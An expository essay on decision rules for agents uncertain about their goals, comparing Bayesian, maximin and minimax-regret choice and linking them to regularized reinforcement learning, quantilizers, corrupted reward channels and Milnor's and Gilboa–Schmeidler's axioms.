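# When an agent should treat uncertainty about its goals as an adversary

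## Three rules for acting under an uncertain goal

A person, government or computer program faces goal uncertainty when it does not know which of several goals it ought to pursue. For example, a civil servant can have an ambiguous mandate, and a scheduling program can serve a user who has never said how much money an hour of her time is worth. Textbook decision theory mostly assumes that agents know their goals and are unsure only about what their actions will bring about. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for agents that must act under goal uncertainty. Under two of the best known, the agent chooses as though a hostile opponent were going to pick its goal.

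### Rewards, policies and unknown probabilities

A reward function gives outcomes or actions a numerical score, with higher scores being better. Here each reward function is one candidate for what the agent's goal should be. A policy specifies what the agent does, possibly at random, in each situation it might meet. Because the world involves chance, one policy can lead to many different scores. The usual summary is the expected reward, which is the sum of the possible scores, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a policy that earns 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise has an expected reward of 3. We write $V(\pi,R)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$.

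*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) considers a program that makes decisions for a user. The user can state upper and lower bounds on how good each action is, or the program can draw conclusions from the user's behavior. Each answer to a question such as "is this worth at least 7?" rules out some candidate reward functions, and the remaining ones form the uncertainty set.

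It matters whether the agent can put probabilities on the members of that set. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, as a fire insurer does, and "uncertainty" for nearly unique cases that belong to no such group. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, when the agent does not assign definite probabilities. Doubt about goals looks like a good example, because nobody keeps statistics on how often agents in a given position turned out to have one true goal rather than another.

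Knight thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at issue, because the person estimates the chances anyway and feels toward the estimate as toward any other probability. He did not infer that uncertainty calls for pessimism. But many people do behave as if the distinction mattered. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) describes Ellsberg's observation that people would rather bet on a ball from an urn whose mix of colours they know than from one whose mix they don't, whichever colour they are betting on. If the known urn is half black and half red, no probabilities fit this pattern. Black and red would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn, but the two must add up to one. This does not settle whether such people are making a mistake.

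### The rules

An agent should not choose an option if another does at least as well under every candidate goal and better under at least one. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls this principle nearly universally accepted, and adds that there is no clearly best way to choose among the remaining options. The three rules are proposed ways to make that choice.

The Bayesian rule puts a probability $p(R)$ on each reward function and selects the policy with the highest average expected reward:

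$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{R} p(R)\,V(\pi,R)$$

Statisticians call the probabilities that the agent starts with its prior.

Maximin, or Wald's rule, uses no probabilities over goals. The agent finds the lowest expected reward that each policy earns anywhere in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{R}$, and chooses the policy for which this lowest figure is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}} V(\pi,R)$$

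Minimax regret, or Savage's rule, also does without probabilities over goals, but it works with shortfalls. The regret of a policy under a reward function is the gap between what the policy earns and the most that any policy could earn under that same reward function. The agent chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{R\in\mathcal{R}} \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi',R)-V(\pi,R)\Big]$$

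The word "regret" is a little misleading, since the agent may never find out what it missed. Regret only measures how far the agent's choice falls short of the best one.

Minimizing average regret is equivalent to maximizing average reward, so there is no separate Bayesian rule for regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that average regret equals the average of the best attainable rewards minus the policy's own average reward, and the choice of policy doesn't affect the best attainable rewards. The equivalence doesn't hold in general for worst cases, because the goal under which a policy earns least need not be the goal under which it falls furthest short of the best attainable reward. Manski notes that maximin and minimax regret agree only in special cases, chiefly when the best attainable reward is the same under every candidate goal.

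### A table with four options

Suppose the agent has three candidate goals and four options. Option A suits Goal 1, B suits Goal 2, C is a compromise, and N is to do nothing. The last column uses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 for the three goals.

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Lowest reward | Largest regret | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.45 |
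| B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.45 |
| C (compromise) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.94 |
| N (do nothing) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

No option beats another under every goal, so the near-universal principle gives no way to choose among them. Under maximin the agent does nothing (N), which guarantees 0.1 whatever the true goal, while the other three options can all end with nothing. Under minimax regret it picks C. The highest available payoff is 5 under Goals 1 and 2 and 0.1 under Goal 3. C falls short of these by 2, 2 and 0.1, so its largest regret is 2. N matches the highest payoff under Goal 3 but falls short by 4.9 under each of the others.

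With the stated probabilities, the Bayesian rule also leads to C, which averages 2.94. This agreement depends on those probabilities. If Goal 3 stays at 0.02 and probability shifts from Goal 2 to Goal 1, C still averages 2.94, but A averages five times the probability of Goal 1 and overtakes C once that probability passes 0.588. The same shift can't change the result under the other two rules, because they don't use probabilities.

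Goal 3 alone determines the maximin choice, even though the agent can earn a reward of at most 0.1 under it. Without Goal 3, the maximin choice changes from N to C, which then guarantees a reward of 3. The minimax regret choice is C either way. A Bayesian agent that thought Goals 1 and 2 equally likely would need to give Goal 3 a probability of nearly 0.97 before it preferred doing nothing.

These rules assume that a point of reward is worth the same under each goal, and maximin also requires the goals to share a zero point.

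In practice people often follow none of the three rules. They pick the likeliest goal and do whatever would be best if it were true, which Manski calls as-if optimization. If Goal 1 has a probability of 0.50, Goal 2 of 0.48 and Goal 3 of 0.02, an as-if optimizer chooses A, which averages 2.5, even though C averages 2.94. The Bayesian rule is easily confused with this one, but differs because it includes the second-likeliest goal in the average. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) makes the same criticism of scientific advice to governments, where researchers settle on one theory among several that fit the evidence equally well. A planner doesn't need to settle on a theory before choosing a policy, and the same is true of an agent that is uncertain about its goal.

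### The imagined opponent

Maximin and minimax regret can both be read as two-move games. The agent commits to a policy, then an opponent who has read the policy picks a reward function from the uncertainty set to score the agent. Regan and Boutilier describe minimax regret this way, with an adversary who chooses the reward to maximize the agent's loss.

The opponents in the two rules have different aims, however. A maximin opponent wants the agent to earn as little as possible. If the agent commits to C, this opponent picks Goal 3, and the agent gets nothing. A regret opponent wants the largest gap between what the agent earns and the most it could have earned under the same goal. With C, that gap is only 0.1 under Goal 3, so this opponent picks Goal 1 or Goal 2, where the gap is 2.

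Acting at random can help an agent because the opponent reads the policy but cannot predict the agent's dice. Without C, N and Goal 3, an agent that commits to A earns 0 when the opponent picks Goal 2, and one that commits to B earns 0 when the opponent picks Goal 1. An agent that commits to tossing a fair coin between A and B expects 2.5 whichever goal the opponent picks. In the full table, randomizing doesn't help, because no mixture guarantees more than 0.1 or brings the largest regret below 2. As Savage (1972) points out in *Foundations of Statistics*, a Bayesian agent never gains from tossing a coin, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

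The opponent also chooses a reward function only once, for the whole run. A policy may run for thousands of steps, and the model would be far harsher if the opponent could change the reward function at each one. Regan and Boutilier impose this restriction because, they argue, the opponent would otherwise have too much power. The restriction makes the problem harder to compute, because minimax regret with a fixed reward function does not appear to split into one small problem per time step, as maximin problems often do.

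How much harm the opponent can do depends mainly on what the uncertainty set contains. So far it has held single reward functions, but it can also hold probability distributions over them. The opponent then picks a prior, and the agent receives its average reward under that prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* presents the three rules as special cases of one family built this way. If the set contains only one prior, the opponent has no choice and the agent is a Bayesian. If it contains every possible prior, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst goal, and the agent is back to the ordinary worst-case rules.

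An intermediate rule lets the opponent choose any probabilities that give Goal 3 no more than 0.02. C's worst possible average is then 2.94, so the maximin agent chooses this compromise over N. It would return to N only if the opponent could give Goal 3 a probability of almost 0.97. So people who complain that maximin is too timid are often objecting to the uncertainty set, the range of probabilities the opponent may choose from.

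### Wald, Savage and the ladder

Abraham Wald built the general theory of statistical decisions around this game in the 1940s, using losses to minimize rather than rewards to maximize. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he thought the worst-case solution reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. He also showed that, under weak conditions, it is the Bayesian solution for the least favourable prior.

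Leonard Savage replaced losses with regrets because of an example that recurs whenever people compare the two rules. A man is about to use a ladder that may be defective. A new one costs him 1. The old one will injure him to the extent of 10 if it is defective, and will do a job worth 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, he should throw the old ladder away for a guaranteed loss of 1, which may be reasonable. Now suppose he can test the ladder for free. If the test has any chance of passing a defective ladder, relying on the test gives him an expected loss above 1 if the ladder is defective. Under maximin, he should therefore still throw the ladder away whatever the test shows, which Savage found absurd.

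Judging choices by their largest regret corrects this fault. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, because the new ladder costs 1 and the lost job was worth 1. If the test is wrong one time in a hundred in either direction, a man who follows it has a largest regret of only 0.09.

Savage thought the regret rule could give poor advice. His example is an even-money bet that car engines will be obsolete by 1970. The rule advises tossing a coin to decide whether to accept any even-money bet, but he expected his readers to see at once that betting against obsolescence was the sound investment. He defended the rule only when the largest regret is small compared with what is at stake. An agent can then answer anyone who recommends a different choice by pointing out that its own choice cannot fall short of the best available one by more than that amount. The critic usually can't say the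 same. In the four-option table the largest regret is 2 and the best reward is 5, so this defence is only moderately strong there.

### Doubt about goals, facts and situations

In the ladder puzzle, the man knows what he wants but is uncertain about the facts. Most of the classical theory concerns this kind of uncertainty. One of Wald's examples is an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what proportion is defective. Relabeling the columns of the table "rain", "sun" and "snow" changes none of the calculations, which makes it tempting to apply a result about one kind of uncertainty directly to another.

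The Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over time, describes facts, goals and situations separately. It specifies the states of the world, the agent's available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward function, a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and the probabilities of the starting states. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines an uncertain problem as a finite list of such processes with the same states, actions and discount. The processes may differ in their transition probabilities (doubt about facts), in their reward functions (doubt about goals), or in where the agent starts (one form of doubt about situations, meaning doubt about which of the possible circumstances the agent will actually face).

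An agent with a false belief about the facts will eventually see a prediction fail. An agent can also usually see what situation it is in, even if it could not have said beforehand how often that situation would arise. But an agent with the wrong goal gets no such warning, because it scores itself by the reward function it has and may score well. Regan and Boutilier note that state transitions can be observed, while a reward function, outside a few simple settings, cannot. Unless somebody supplies the missing information, the agent will remain uncertain about its goal however long it runs. So a worst-case method's success against unknown facts or unfamiliar situations is evidence that it will work for uncertain goals only if the reason for that success also applies to goals.

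Wald granted that Nature can hardly wish the experimenter harm, but suggested that, since Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. This argument is weak, because not knowing how Nature chose is no evidence that it chose out of spite. If the probabilities in the table are right, an agent that does nothing for fear of Goal 3 also gives up 2.84 in average reward. But if errors in goals tend to occur where a plan is most vulnerable to them, they can do the same damage as a spiteful opponent, and an agent that prepares for one may do well.

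## Theorems linking an adversary to a prior

In a wide class of problems, an agent that prepares for a spiteful opponent chooses an action that a Bayesian agent with a particular, very pessimistic prior could also choose. Wald showed this for statistical decisions, and the result carries over to uncertainty about goals. Anyone who doubts that the opponent is a good model can therefore ask whether the matching prior is credible, which turns part of the dispute about adversaries into a dispute about beliefs.

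### Reversing the order of play

In the maximin game the agent commits to a policy and then the opponent replies. Now reverse the order. The opponent first announces a prior $p$ over the goals, and the agent replies with whatever policy has the highest average reward under it. The agent can't lose by moving second, since it knows more. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, gives conditions under which it doesn't gain either:

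$$\max_{\pi}\min_{p}\sum_{R}p(R)\,V(\pi,R)\;=\;\min_{p}\max_{\pi}\sum_{R}p(R)\,V(\pi,R)$$

The left side is the most that a maximin agent can guarantee. The right side is the most that a Bayesian agent can earn when the opponent picks the prior that leaves it worst off, called the least favourable prior. We write $v$ for their common value. A maximin policy earns at least $v$ under every prior, and no policy can earn more than $v$ under the least favourable one. So the maximin policy is a best reply to the least favourable prior, and a Bayesian agent that believed this prior could rationally choose it too.

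The theorem requires that the agent can mix its options at random and that the uncertainty set is convex, meaning that every blend of two priors in the set is also in the set. (The set of mixed options and the uncertainty set must also be closed and bounded, which is automatic with finitely many options and goals.) The earlier choice between A and B, with only Goals 1 and 2 possible, shows why both conditions matter. A Bayesian who thinks the two goals equally likely expects 2.5, and the agent can guarantee that much only by tossing a coin. If the opponent can announce "certainly Goal 1" or "certainly Goal 2" but no blend, an agent that moves second gets 5, and tossing a coin is not a best reply to either announcement. It is a best reply only when the set includes the half-and-half prior.

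Adding blends of the listed goals does not lower a maximin agent's worst-case score, because an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. But the least favourable prior may then be a blend that nobody had in mind when they drew up the list.

The converse of the theorem is false. Under the half-and-half prior, choosing A alone averages 2.5, the same as the coin toss. A Bayesian with that prior may therefore choose A, which a maximin agent would never do because A earns nothing if the true goal is Goal 2.

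### The priors behind the table

The maximin choice in the four-option table was to do nothing (N). One least favourable prior puts all the weight on Goal 3, under which no option earns more than 0.1. Any prior that gives Goal 3 at least 0.98 is also least favourable, because N is still the best choice and the agent can expect to earn no more than 0.1.

For minimax regret, the opponent picks the prior that makes the best policy's average regret as large as possible. Putting half the weight on Goal 1 and half on Goal 2 does this. The average regrets are 2.5 for A and for B, 2 for C and 4.9 for N, so the agent picks C, whose average regret equals its worst-case regret of 2. Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 works equally well. Putting weight on Goal 3 would only help the agent, because C's regret there is just 0.1.

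The maximin agent acts as if Goal 3 were nearly certain, and the minimax regret agent acts as if it were impossible. A Bayesian agent that gives Goal 3 a probability of 0.02 is much closer to the regret agent's view, which is why both chose C.

Neither prior should be read as something the agent has learned about its goal. Suppose the agent gains a fifth option that earns 6 under Goal 3 and nothing under the other two. The maximin policy becomes C with probability two thirds and the new option with probability one third, which guarantees 2. The least favourable prior now assigns Goal 3 a probability of one third. The agent has received no evidence about its goal, so a belief about the true goal should not have changed, yet the probability that rationalizes its behavior has dropped from almost one to a third.

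### One averaged goal

A Bayesian agent is less cautious than people tend to expect. If it can learn nothing more about its goal, it acts just as it would if it were certain that its goal was the average of the candidates.

For a single decision this is plain arithmetic. It also holds for an agent that acts over many steps, provided that it knows how the world responds to its actions. A policy fixes how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later visits for less. Write this frequency as $\mu_\pi(s,a)$. As Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, note, expected reward is linear in these frequencies. It is linear in the rewards as well, so the average over goals moves inside the sum:

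$$\sum_{R}p(R)\,V(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\bar R(s,a),\qquad \bar R(s,a)=\sum_{R}p(R)\,R(s,a)$$

The agent maximizes the mean reward function $\bar R$. In the four-option table, $\bar R$ is the average-reward column, and the agent behaves exactly as it would if it were sure those four numbers were its goal. Its behavior can differ when it can learn more about its goal before committing, because it can then plan to act differently under different goals.

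People who favour adversarial models fairly object that the agent is still maximising a single score, the mean reward function $\bar R$. If the prior is wrong in some region of the policy space where $\bar R$ is very high, averaging gives no protection against that error.

But the minimax theorem makes this complaint hard to sustain. A maximin policy is a best reply to some prior, so it is optimal for that prior's mean reward function. A maximin agent with nothing more to learn therefore behaves like a confident agent with an unusual goal. Any protection it has must come from that goal being better to pursue, or from how the agent chooses among policies that are equally good under that goal, as with the coin toss.

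### An opponent that pays for its choices

So far the opponent has been free to choose any prior in the set. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who were interested in economic policy made with doubtful models, let it choose any prior at all but charge it for moving away from a reference prior $p$. The charge is $\theta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are the same. The agent values a policy at the lowest total the opponent can reach:

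$$\min_{q}\Big[\sum_R q(R)V(\pi,R)+\theta\sum_R q(R)\log\frac{q(R)}{p(R)}\Big]=-\theta\log\sum_R p(R)\,e^{-V(\pi,R)/\theta}$$

The opponent's best choice of $q(R)$ is proportional to $p(R)\,e^{-V(\pi,R)/\theta}$, so it shifts probability toward the goals under which the policy earns least. With a large $\theta$ the opponent can hardly afford to move, and the value approaches the ordinary Bayesian average. With $\theta$ near zero moving is almost free, and the value approaches the worst case. With reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the table's options come out as follows:

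| $\theta$ | A or B | C (compromise) | N (do nothing) | Probability of Goal 3 that the opponent picks against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain average) | 2.45 | 2.94 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 2.93 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.68 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

At $\theta=1$ the opponent multiplies the probability of Goal 3 by more than fourteen, and C still scores well above N. N overtakes C only when $\theta$ falls below about 0.026. To make Goal 3 certain, the opponent incurs a penalty of $\theta\log(1/0.02)$, or about $3.9\,\theta$, which the agent adds to C's score. Below that threshold, the penalty is less than the 0.1 that N guarantees.

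That comparison assumes the agent must pick a single option. If it can randomize, it shifts gradually from C to N as $\theta$ falls. It starts mixing in N once $\theta$ drops below about 0.41, and at $\theta=0.02$ it chooses N about 95% of the time. It never drops C entirely as long as the opponent is penalized at all for moving away from the reference prior. If the agent always chose N, the opponent would have no reason to move, and under the reference prior, adding a little C clearly raises the agent's expected payoff.

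The right-hand side of the formula involves no opponent and ranks policies in the same order as the average of $-e^{-V(\pi,R)/\theta}$ under the original prior. A Bayesian agent would therefore make the same choices if it still gave Goal 3 a probability of 0.02 but disliked uneven results across goals, so that a drop from 0.1 to 0 hurt more than a rise from 3 to 3.1 helped. Someone who finds the opponent far-fetched can accept the whole method on those grounds. Under either reading, somebody still has to choose $\theta$, because the theorem doesn't determine it.

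### Randomness as protection

A second family of results concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Programmers often add a regularizer to the objective, such as a bonus for entropy (acting unpredictably) or a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\pi_0$. They have mostly done this without adversaries in mind, often to keep the program exploring. But the regularized objective also equals a worst case over changes to the reward.

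Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work this out in detail for the KL penalty. Let $r(a)$ be the reward for action $a$, and let the opponent subtract $\Delta r(a)$ from it. For a single step,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\min_{\Delta r}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\Delta r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\,\Delta r(a)}\le 1$$

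Under the constraint, the opponent can lower some rewards only by raising others. Its best move is to subtract $\Delta r(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ from the reward for each action $a$, which lowers the reward for actions that the agent is more likely to choose than the reference policy is.

In one of their illustrations, Brekelmans and colleagues use two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. If the reference policy picks each half the time and $\beta=1$, the best regularized policy picks the first action about 57% of the time. The opponent lowers the first action's reward by 0.14 and raises the other's by 0.16. Both are then worth 0.96, so the agent is indifferent between them, as it was between A and B under the half-and-half prior. This is another instance of the minimax theorem. Husain and colleagues use a version of the theorem to prove more generally that, for any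 concave objective, the regularized policy is optimal for the single worst-case reward function.

In a larger example, Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where it earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. When the agent was next to the pill, the implied opponent cut the reward for moving toward the pill and raised the reward for moving toward the water. With weak regularization, the opponent could change the rewards only a little, and the agent took almost the same route every time.

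*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves the converse: if the agent knows how the world behaves and doubts only the rewards, its worst-case problem can be rewritten as a regularized one, with a penalty that depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. The standard method for solving the problem then converges as fast as it does without uncertainty.

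These theorems show that ordinary training can produce a policy that does best in the worst case over some set of rewards, but they don't show that anybody should worry about that set. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved the result for a plain entropy bonus with no reference policy. In the two-action example, their version gives a "worst case" of 1.65, which is higher than the better action's actual reward of 1.1. The set of altered rewards leaves out the original reward function, and Eysenbach and Levine warn that the method isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues fix the problem by putting the reference policy back in. This doesn't change the learned policy, only the set of rewards it is said to guard against.

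*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that for any set of reward functions there is a single reward function whose entropy-regularized solution is the worst-case policy for the whole set. The proof takes the worst-case policy $\pi^*$ and defines the new reward as $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Writing down this reward requires already knowing $\pi^*$, so the equivalence doesn't help to find it.

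The protection is also limited. With two equally likely reference actions and $\beta=1$, the opponent can never cut either reward by more than $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however much it raises the other. The guarantee therefore does not cover a reward that is too high by 5. For an action that the reference policy takes one time in a thousand, the limit rises to 6.9. The agent is thus more cautious about high rewards for actions the reference policy rarely takes, which is sensible if that policy comes from people who mostly avoid disasters.

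### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), is a decision rule built around the same suspicion. It starts from a base distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one, and then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution instead of taking the top-ranked action.

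Suppose each action can cause harm that the proxy doesn't measure. The quantilizer takes each action with at most $1/q$ times its probability under the base distribution. If harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. This bound holds however much the proxy differs from the true reward.

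For example, suppose the base distribution chooses evenly among 1,000 plans, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an average hidden harm of 0.02. An opponent who controls where the harm falls can put all of it on one plan, which then has a harm of 20. An agent that maximizes the proxy always takes the top plan, so the opponent puts the harm there and the agent's net score is about −19. A quantilizer with $q=0.2$ takes each of the best 200 plans with probability 0.005. Its average proxy score is 0.9 and its expected harm is at most 0.1, so its average net score is at least 0.8 wherever the opponent puts the harm. Imitating the base distribution gives an average of only 0.48.

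No other policy guarantees more than 0.8 in this example. An opponent with a fixed budget does the most damage by assigning the harm to the action the agent has raised furthest above its base probability, so the agent should cap that increase and, within the cap, favour the highest-scoring actions, which makes it a quantilizer. The choice of $q$ balances the proxy score lost by sampling more widely against the harm avoided, and the best value here is 0.2.

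Since the quantilizer is a maximin policy, some prior must make it a Bayesian choice. In this example, the prior's expected hidden cost is zero for plans that score below 0.8 and equals the excess over 0.8 for plans that score higher, so a plan that scores 0.95 has an expected cost of 0.15. These costs average 0.02 across the base distribution, as they should. The quantilizer therefore acts as if the proxy were reliable up to 0.8 and any score above that added no real value. For a proxy that nobody has tested at the extremes, this prior seems to me much more believable than near-certainty about Goal 3.

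The guarantee assumes that actions drawn from the base distribution have low hidden costs on average, and that these costs are never negative. *When to use quantilization* defends the first assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures but is unlikely to overlook mistakes she often makes herself. The second assumption is harder to defend, because if ordinary actions have hidden benefits that the proxy misses, a quantilizer can discard those actions, and the bound doesn't count the loss.

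*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) replaces the budget of hidden cost with a limit on how many states can show a false reward. Its agent explores every state, then settles in a random one whose observed reward passes a threshold. If 1% of states are corrupt and observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best threshold is 0.9. A tenth of the states pass it and at most one in ten of those is corrupt, so the agent's true reward averages at least 0.81. An agent that went straight to the highest observed reward might well end up in a corrupt state and earn no true reward.

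The main objection to quantilizers is that their bound weakens over a sequence of decisions. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent samples from the top 10% at each of three steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as the base distribution does, and that sequence may be harmful even if each step is harmless alone. To keep the overall factor at 10 across 100 decisions, the agent would need a $q$ of about 0.977 for each decision. It would then discard only the worst 2.3% of the base distribution each time and do little more than imitate it. Ranking whole plans avoids the compounding but requires a trusted distribution over them.

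### When the set contains opposites

All of these limited opponents leave the agent something to work with, whether a reference prior, a reference policy or a base distribution. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows what happens without one. He measures regret as a share of what is at stake, because multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies ordinary regret by ten without changing which policy is best:

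$$\text{proportional regret}=\frac{\text{best attainable reward}-\text{reward earned}}{\text{best attainable reward}-\text{worst attainable reward}}$$

Proportional regret runs from 0 for an optimal policy to 1 for the worst possible one. Suppose the uncertainty set contains some reward function $R$ and its reverse, $-R$. A policy with proportional regret $x$ under $R$ has proportional regret $1-x$ under $-R$, and one of those numbers is at least a half, so every policy has a worst-case proportional regret of at least one half. Turner calls this a no-free-lunch theorem. The condition is easy to meet, since any set that lets the reward of each state vary freely between two fixed numbers contains such a pair, up to a change of scale. Maximin does no better, because no policy can guarantee more than zero under both $R$ and $-R$.

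The theorem applies to an agent that never finds out which goal is true. Turner shows that later correction can limit the loss. If a supervisor can switch the agent to the right policy after $t$ steps, and the agent can always return to its starting point within $k$ more, it loses a share of at most $1-\gamma^{t+k}$ in the worst case, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 20 steps in all, this bound is about 0.18. If the agent must make an irreversible choice before the correction arrives, the correction can fail completely.

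Using a prior doesn't automatically remove the difficulty. A Bayesian who thinks $R$ and $-R$ equally likely has a mean reward function of zero and no reason to prefer any policy. If the probability of $R$ rises to 0.51, the mean becomes $0.02R$, and the agent pursues $R$ just as it would if $R$ were certain. It loses nothing if $R$ is the true goal and everything if $-R$ is, so its average loss is 0.49 of the maximum. A policy that splits the difference loses 0.5 of the maximum either way. The Bayesian therefore risks a total loss to reduce the average loss by 0.01. This is the right choice if the 0.51 reflects real evidence and the average is what counts, but if somebody made the number up, there is no reason to expect the gain.

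Equivalence theorems can't distinguish these two cases, because they can supply a prior for a maximin policy but don't show whether anyone should believe it. If a person's evidence gives Goal 3 a probability of 0.02, a theorem that links a probability of 0.98 to a cautious choice is no reason to act as if 0.98 were correct.

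## Axioms: what each rule gives up

Axioms are conditions on an agent's choices, so they can be used to judge a rule without asking whether anyone believes the prior behind it. One axiom is that renaming the goals shouldn't change what the agent does. A person can accept or reject this without any opinion about how likely any goal is.

### Milnor's comparison

The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the main decision rules this way, and in the version he published in 1954 he checked them against ten conditions. His Bayesian is one who gives every possibility the same probability. These five conditions do most to separate the rules:

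| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming goals or options changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An option that scores higher under every goal ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Listing a goal twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a constant to every score under one goal changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding an option doesn't reorder the old ones | Yes | Yes | No |

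Milnor proved that equal probabilities is the only rule that ranks all the options and meets the conditions here other than the one about listing a goal twice. It fails that one, so no rule can meet all five.

The failure occurs in the four-option table if somebody lists Goal 1 twice. With equal probabilities, C averages 2 and A averages 1.67 before the duplication. Afterward, A averages 2.5 and C averages 2.25, so the agent switches to A. This is a serious fault when the columns are goals, because whoever writes the list has to decide how finely to divide the candidates, and two versions of a goal may differ in ways that don't affect the choice.

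A Bayesian with a considered prior avoids the fault by splitting Goal 1's probability between the two copies. She gives up the condition about names because she thinks some goals are more likely than others. The economist Eric Maskin classes that condition with those that express ignorance, which he separates from those that are merely reasonable. An agent whose evidence favours some goals over others has no reason to accept the condition about names.

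Even an agent with no evidence about its goals should hesitate to treat its uncertainty as an adversary. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof of a theorem by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The theorem assumes that the names of the goals don't matter, that the agent may merge two goals if each option it is comparing scores the same under both, and that its ranking is transitive and respects a weak form of dominance. Under these assumptions, only an option's best and worst scores can matter. For example, suppose one option scores 0, 5 and 5 under three goals, and another scores 0, 0 and 5. Renaming the goals shows that the second option is as good as one that scores 5, 0 and 0. This renamed option and the first option each score the same under Goals 2 and 3, so the agent may merge those goals. That leaves (0, 5) and (5,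 0), which differ only in the names of the goals, so (0, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 5) are equally good.

But (0, 5, 5) earns more under Goal 2 and never earns less, so it is the better option by a principle that Manski calls nearly universally accepted. Plain maximin also ranks the two equally, because the worst case for both is 0, and it needs a separate tie-breaking rule to select (0, 5, 5).

Milnor's theorem shows that every rule gives up at least one desirable condition, but it doesn't settle which one to give up. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, makes that choice for its own field. It treats the condition about added options as particularly important and the one about duplicates as not important at all, and so favours assigning equal probabilities. I expect many people would weigh the two conditions the other way round for an agent with uncertain goals.

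### Paying for a hedge

Most agents have some information but no exact prior. Maximin over a set of priors is a rule for these agents. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) lists axioms that an agent satisfies exactly when it chooses as if it had such a set and maximized its lowest average reward across it.

Most of the conditions are standard. The agent can rank any two options, its rankings are transitive and continuous, and it ranks one option at least as high as another if the first is at least as good in every state. The independence axiom differs from its usual form, which requires an agent that prefers $f$ to $g$ also to prefer a lottery between $f$ and $h$ to the same lottery between $g$ and $h$, for any $h$.

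Ellsberg's unknown urn shows why a rule that ranks bets by their lowest average payoff must weaken the independence axiom. Suppose that a correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100, and that a person's set of priors includes every probability of black from 0.3 to 0.7. The lowest average payoff is $30 for a bet on black and $30 for a bet on red. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, she wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the coin toss is worth $50. Full independence forbids valuing the coin toss above either bet. If black and red are equally good, a coin toss between them must be as good as a coin toss between red and red, which is a bet on red.

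Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when $h$ is constant, meaning it pays the same in every state, because mixing in a constant can't hedge a bet. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a lottery between two equally good options is at least as good as either.

A Bayesian will say that the coin adds nothing, because someone with no reason to favour black over red already expects to win half her bets on black. The axioms don't settle this, because uncertainty aversion assumes that hedging can be valuable. Only people who find the Ellsberg preferences sensible will accept that assumption. Accepting it has other drawbacks, including that the agent may want to abandon its plan when evidence arrives.

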